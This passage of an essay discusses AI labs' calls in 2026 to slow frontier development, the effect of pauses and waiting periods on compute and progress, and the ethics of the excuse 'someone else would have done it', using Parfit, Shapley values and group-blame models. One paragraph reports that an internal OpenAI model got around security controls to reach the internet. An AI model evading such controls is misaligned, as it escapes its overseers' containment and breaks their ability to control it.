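
His essay also explains why slowing down is difficult. He thinks progress comes mainly from compute, and that to stay at the frontier OpenAI had to acquire a great deal of it and now has to automate research. He thinks the strongest argument for training better models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this reasoning circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to powerful AI. On the day the essay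 came out, OpenAI announced that it was making good progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower progress, and that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within hours. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports that he believed "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

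Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

The companies have since delayed some work on their own. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the main training of its next model from November to at least January, to improve security and alignment. No security incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*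 (Lotz, 2026).

Six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants, and Anthropic may recover some of it. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute rises by about 30% in six weeks, so a company that keeps buying chips and improving its methods could train a larger model in January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time. He has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. That could have a more lasting effect than the pause, because it slows capabilities work.

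Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company released three major models between the September essay and its stock-market listing. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promise to admit independent evaluators but says labs are not giving them the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

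Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. If a lab trained a new model every six months and needed each one to start work on the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it by a third to a half. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But if automated research shortened the cycle to one month, a 60- to 90-day wait would make the cycle three to four times as long. The rule would therefore slow progress only a little at the current pace, but much more if AI systems began to improve each other rapidly.

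Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian countries might continue. Even a pause that everyone joined would lose much of its effect if companies kept building data centers. Suppose all developers stopped training frontier models for a year and algorithms stood still, but the available compute still grew 4.1-fold. When training resumed, the larger runs would recover about seven months of progress, leaving a lasting delay of less than five months. To make the delay last the full year, governments would have to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

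## Whether "someone else would have done it" removes responsibility

Rivals usually catch up within months, so almost anyone who has sped up AI can say that somebody else would soon have done the same. Geoffrey Hinton said so in May 2023, when he left Google and began to warn about AI. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

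"Someone else would have done it" is a partly reasonable excuse. If a rival was three months away from the same result, whoever got there first is responsible for AI arriving three months earlier, not for everything it later does. Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly on these grounds. People often go further and conclude that a step does hardly any harm if it would have happened anyway.

### Small speed-ups and large stakes

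Christiano disagreed when a reader suggested that his work must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway. He replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and he thought the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

Even a short speed-up can matter if it affects everyone. Suppose reaching advanced AI a year earlier would lower humanity's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point, which fits Christiano's guess of less than one point. A speed-up of one week would then lower the chance by about 0.002 points, or about 150,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that nobody should ignore a tiny chance when the stakes are this high, and points out that we would not want nuclear engineers to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.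 The same arithmetic can support going faster. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, a week's delay would mean about 115,000 more deaths.

The AI safety company Conjecture replied directly to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues that another researcher is less certain to make the same advance than it may seem, because few researchers work at the cutting edge and an idea that is obvious to one may not occur to the others. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason in steps, which a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it spread.

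Conjecture also argues that because progress is exponential, a slight gain now could bring a catastrophe forward significantly. That doesn't follow unless the gain also raises the growth rate, since a one-off gain brings near and distant milestones forward by the same amount of time.

Conjecture makes the better point that researchers who can earn money and prestige by advancing AI will find arguments for doing so more easily than arguments against. Any group can also go ahead without the consent of the rest. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a risky advance is justified, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. Conjecture therefore wants people who fear AGI to have an overwhelming case before they speed it up.

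It also warns that if every alignment researcher excused a small speed-up in this way, the speed-ups would add up. Their combined effect can be much larger than their sum.

### Three labs and a slower industry

Suppose Lab A would reach a result today, Lab B in three months, Lab C in six months, and the rest of the industry in four years. If only A were absent, B would reach the result three months later. Removing only B or only C would cause no delay, because A would still finish today. The three individual delays add up to three months, but if all three labs were absent, the result would arrive four years late.

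B and C can truthfully say that they made no difference, and A that it made very little, but a critic would also be right that together they brought the result forward by four years. Their individual effects are small because the other labs would have replaced any one that was missing. When people depend on each other, as two co-founders may, their individual effects instead add up to more than their joint effect.

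Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends dividing the combined effect with a method named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as each participant's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it for the labs, we add them to the world one at a time, in every possible order, and record how many months each saves when it joins:

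| Order of joining | Months saved by A | Months saved by B | Months saved by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 42 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 3 | 42 |
| Average | 18.5 | 15.5 | 14 |

When B joins first, for example, it brings the result forward from 48 months to 3. A then saves the last three months, and C adds nothing. The averages are about 1.54 years for A, 1.29 for B and 1.17 for C, which add up to four years. C's absence would have changed nothing, but C still gets more than a year because it would have mattered a great deal if A and B had not existed.

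The Shapley value still depends on a guess about the counterfactual. If the industry would have needed only one year, the values would fall to 6.5, 3.5 and 2 months, while the effect of removing A alone would still be three months.

The example also assumes that the labs arose independently, but DeepMind helped lead to OpenAI, and OpenAI to Anthropic. If B and C would never have existed without A, removing A alone would cause a four-year delay, and A's Shapley value would be all four years. But it would be strange to conclude that the founders of B and C had no responsibility, because they still chose to start their labs.

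### Outcomes with more than one sufficient cause

A person's share of what a group achieves is a poor guide to what that person should do next. Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. If five people are available, each one's equal share of the rescue is 20 lives, but one of them should leave to save ten people elsewhere, because the other four will save the miners anyway. If only four are available, each share is 25 lives, but nobody should leave even to save fifty others, because all hundred miners would die.

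In both cases each rescuer's Shapley value is an equal share of the rescue, so a rescuer who simply compared that share with the lives at stake elsewhere would choose wrongly. Likewise, if Lab B is deciding on its own whether to close, it should count the effect on the date as zero, not 1.29 years. "Someone else would do it" can therefore be a good reason for a choice, though it is less convincing as a defence against blame.

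Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, so "someone else would have done it" would excuse them both, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group is all three labs for the four-year speed-up, but only Lab A for the final three months.

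Parfit later withdrew part of this. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argues that, judged by results, the pair acted wrongly together but neither acted wrongly individually, given what the other did. He treats blame as a separate question that depends on what each knew and intended.

*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) distinguishes causing an event from making a difference to whether it happens. If someone shoots a man who is already dying of poison, the shot causes his death, although he would have died that evening anyway. One way to explain this is to count an act as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened at a different time or in a different way. By that test, anyone who brings AGI forward is one of its causes, even if AGI was inevitable. But the test can be too broad, because it would also count a breeze that slightly moved the bullet.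 Petersson accepts that we usually ignore such small influences.

*Responsibility and blame* offers a numerical measure of responsibility, based on how much else would have to change before a person's act became decisive. If two people each do enough to break a bottle, each is half responsible. By the same rule, each of the three labs would be one-third responsible for the four-year speed-up. The paper concedes that equal shares can seem unfair when one person contributed far more.

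Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, ask what the group could have done and at what cost. In their example, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do so, and therefore overfishes too. Judged individually, each has almost no blame, because the fish would have died anyway. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate blame for the whole group:

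*blame = reduction in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) ÷ N*

The reduction is how much less likely the harm would have been if the group had coordinated, the extra cost is the added cost of coordinating, and *N* sets how much that cost counts as an excuse. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. Suppose an agreement between the three labs would have cut the chance of a harmful speed-up by 60 percentage points, at an extra cost of half of *N*. The group's blame would be 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. If the agreement needed all three labs, each lab's share would be 0.1.

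On this account, "someone else would have done it" is a strong excuse only if the people involved could not have agreed to stop. If the labs had no practical way to coordinate, they bear almost no blame. The biggest labs' quick support for a slower pace in September 2026 suggests they could at least have discussed one. An agreement that rivals could check and enforce would have been much harder to reach.

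### Knowledge and intention

Parfit distinguishes two views of blame. On what he calls the Causal View, blame depends partly on how much harm a person caused. On the Kantian View, it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. If two people attempt similar murders and one fails by luck, they are equally guilty on the Kantian View. Parfit preferred this view, though he doubted that anyone truly deserves blame.

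The Kantian View makes the exact speed-up less important. Suppose two labs take the same risks for the same reasons, and neither knows how close its rivals are. One turns out to be three months ahead of the next lab and the other three years ahead. The second lab sped up progress much more, but that difference was due to luck.

Hinton has since relied on a defence of this kind. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he felt no guilty regret and would do the same again in the same circumstances. In 2025 he said he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks" (Sun, 2025). This is a better defence than the normal excuse that someone else would have done it, because it doesn't require anyone to know who would have replaced him.

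Ignorance excuses people only if it was reasonable. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a drunk driver, who is still to blame even if he sincerely believes it is safe to drive. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can't plead ignorance, since many of them warned about advanced AI before they started their companies. They need to argue instead that somebody else would have built it less carefully.

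In one of Parfit's cases, a man has drunk poison and will die painfully within minutes. A second person can save someone else's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person should act, because the poisoned man will lose almost nothing and another person will live. A lab that joins a race to make it safer claims to be in a similar position. The comparison works only if the race could not be stopped even if that lab stayed out, and if the lab makes the outcome safer. Evidence that rivals were close supports only the first condition.

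### Who benefits from each story

AI companies and their investors benefit if people think AI is inevitable. On that view, a company that stands aside gives up its profits for nothing, and nobody can blame the companies that continue. Drago adds that the belief helps with recruitment. By his account, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another $500 million. A company that needs such people has an obvious reason to tell them refusing won't change the outcome. Barnett and colleagues end their essay on inevitability with a job advertisement. But Drago also runs an AI start-up, which tries to help people stay in work, and needs recruits who believe the future is still open.

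Critics and founders can both gain from exaggerating how much the founders mattered. The critics' accusation is more striking if the founders sped up AI by five years rather than five weeks, and a founder who seems irreplaceable gets more credit and may raise more money. A lab can also tell investors that it is exceptional and tell critics that its work was bound to happen. Both claims can be true if the lab changed who leads the field but not when the advances happened.

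Drago objects that believing an outcome is inevitable also helps make it so, because people who think there is no alternative won't try to build one. Each of the fishermen, for example, correctly predicts that the others will overfish, but the prediction comes true only because so many of them act on it. AI companies may be doing the same when each continues because it expects the others to.

None of this shows that the trend argument is false. Barnett and colleagues would benefit from their claim whether or not it was true, and evidence about chips or independent inventions is the same whoever cites it. A speaker's interests are a reason to check the evidence more carefully.

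If a lab says it continues only because its rivals would, it could show that it means this by promising to stop if they stopped too, with outside inspectors to check. Parfit discusses a similar promise, to cooperate on condition that everyone else promises the same, which can work if people can communicate and trust each other. A lab that refused to make such a promise even when the inspections were reliable would need another reason for continuing.
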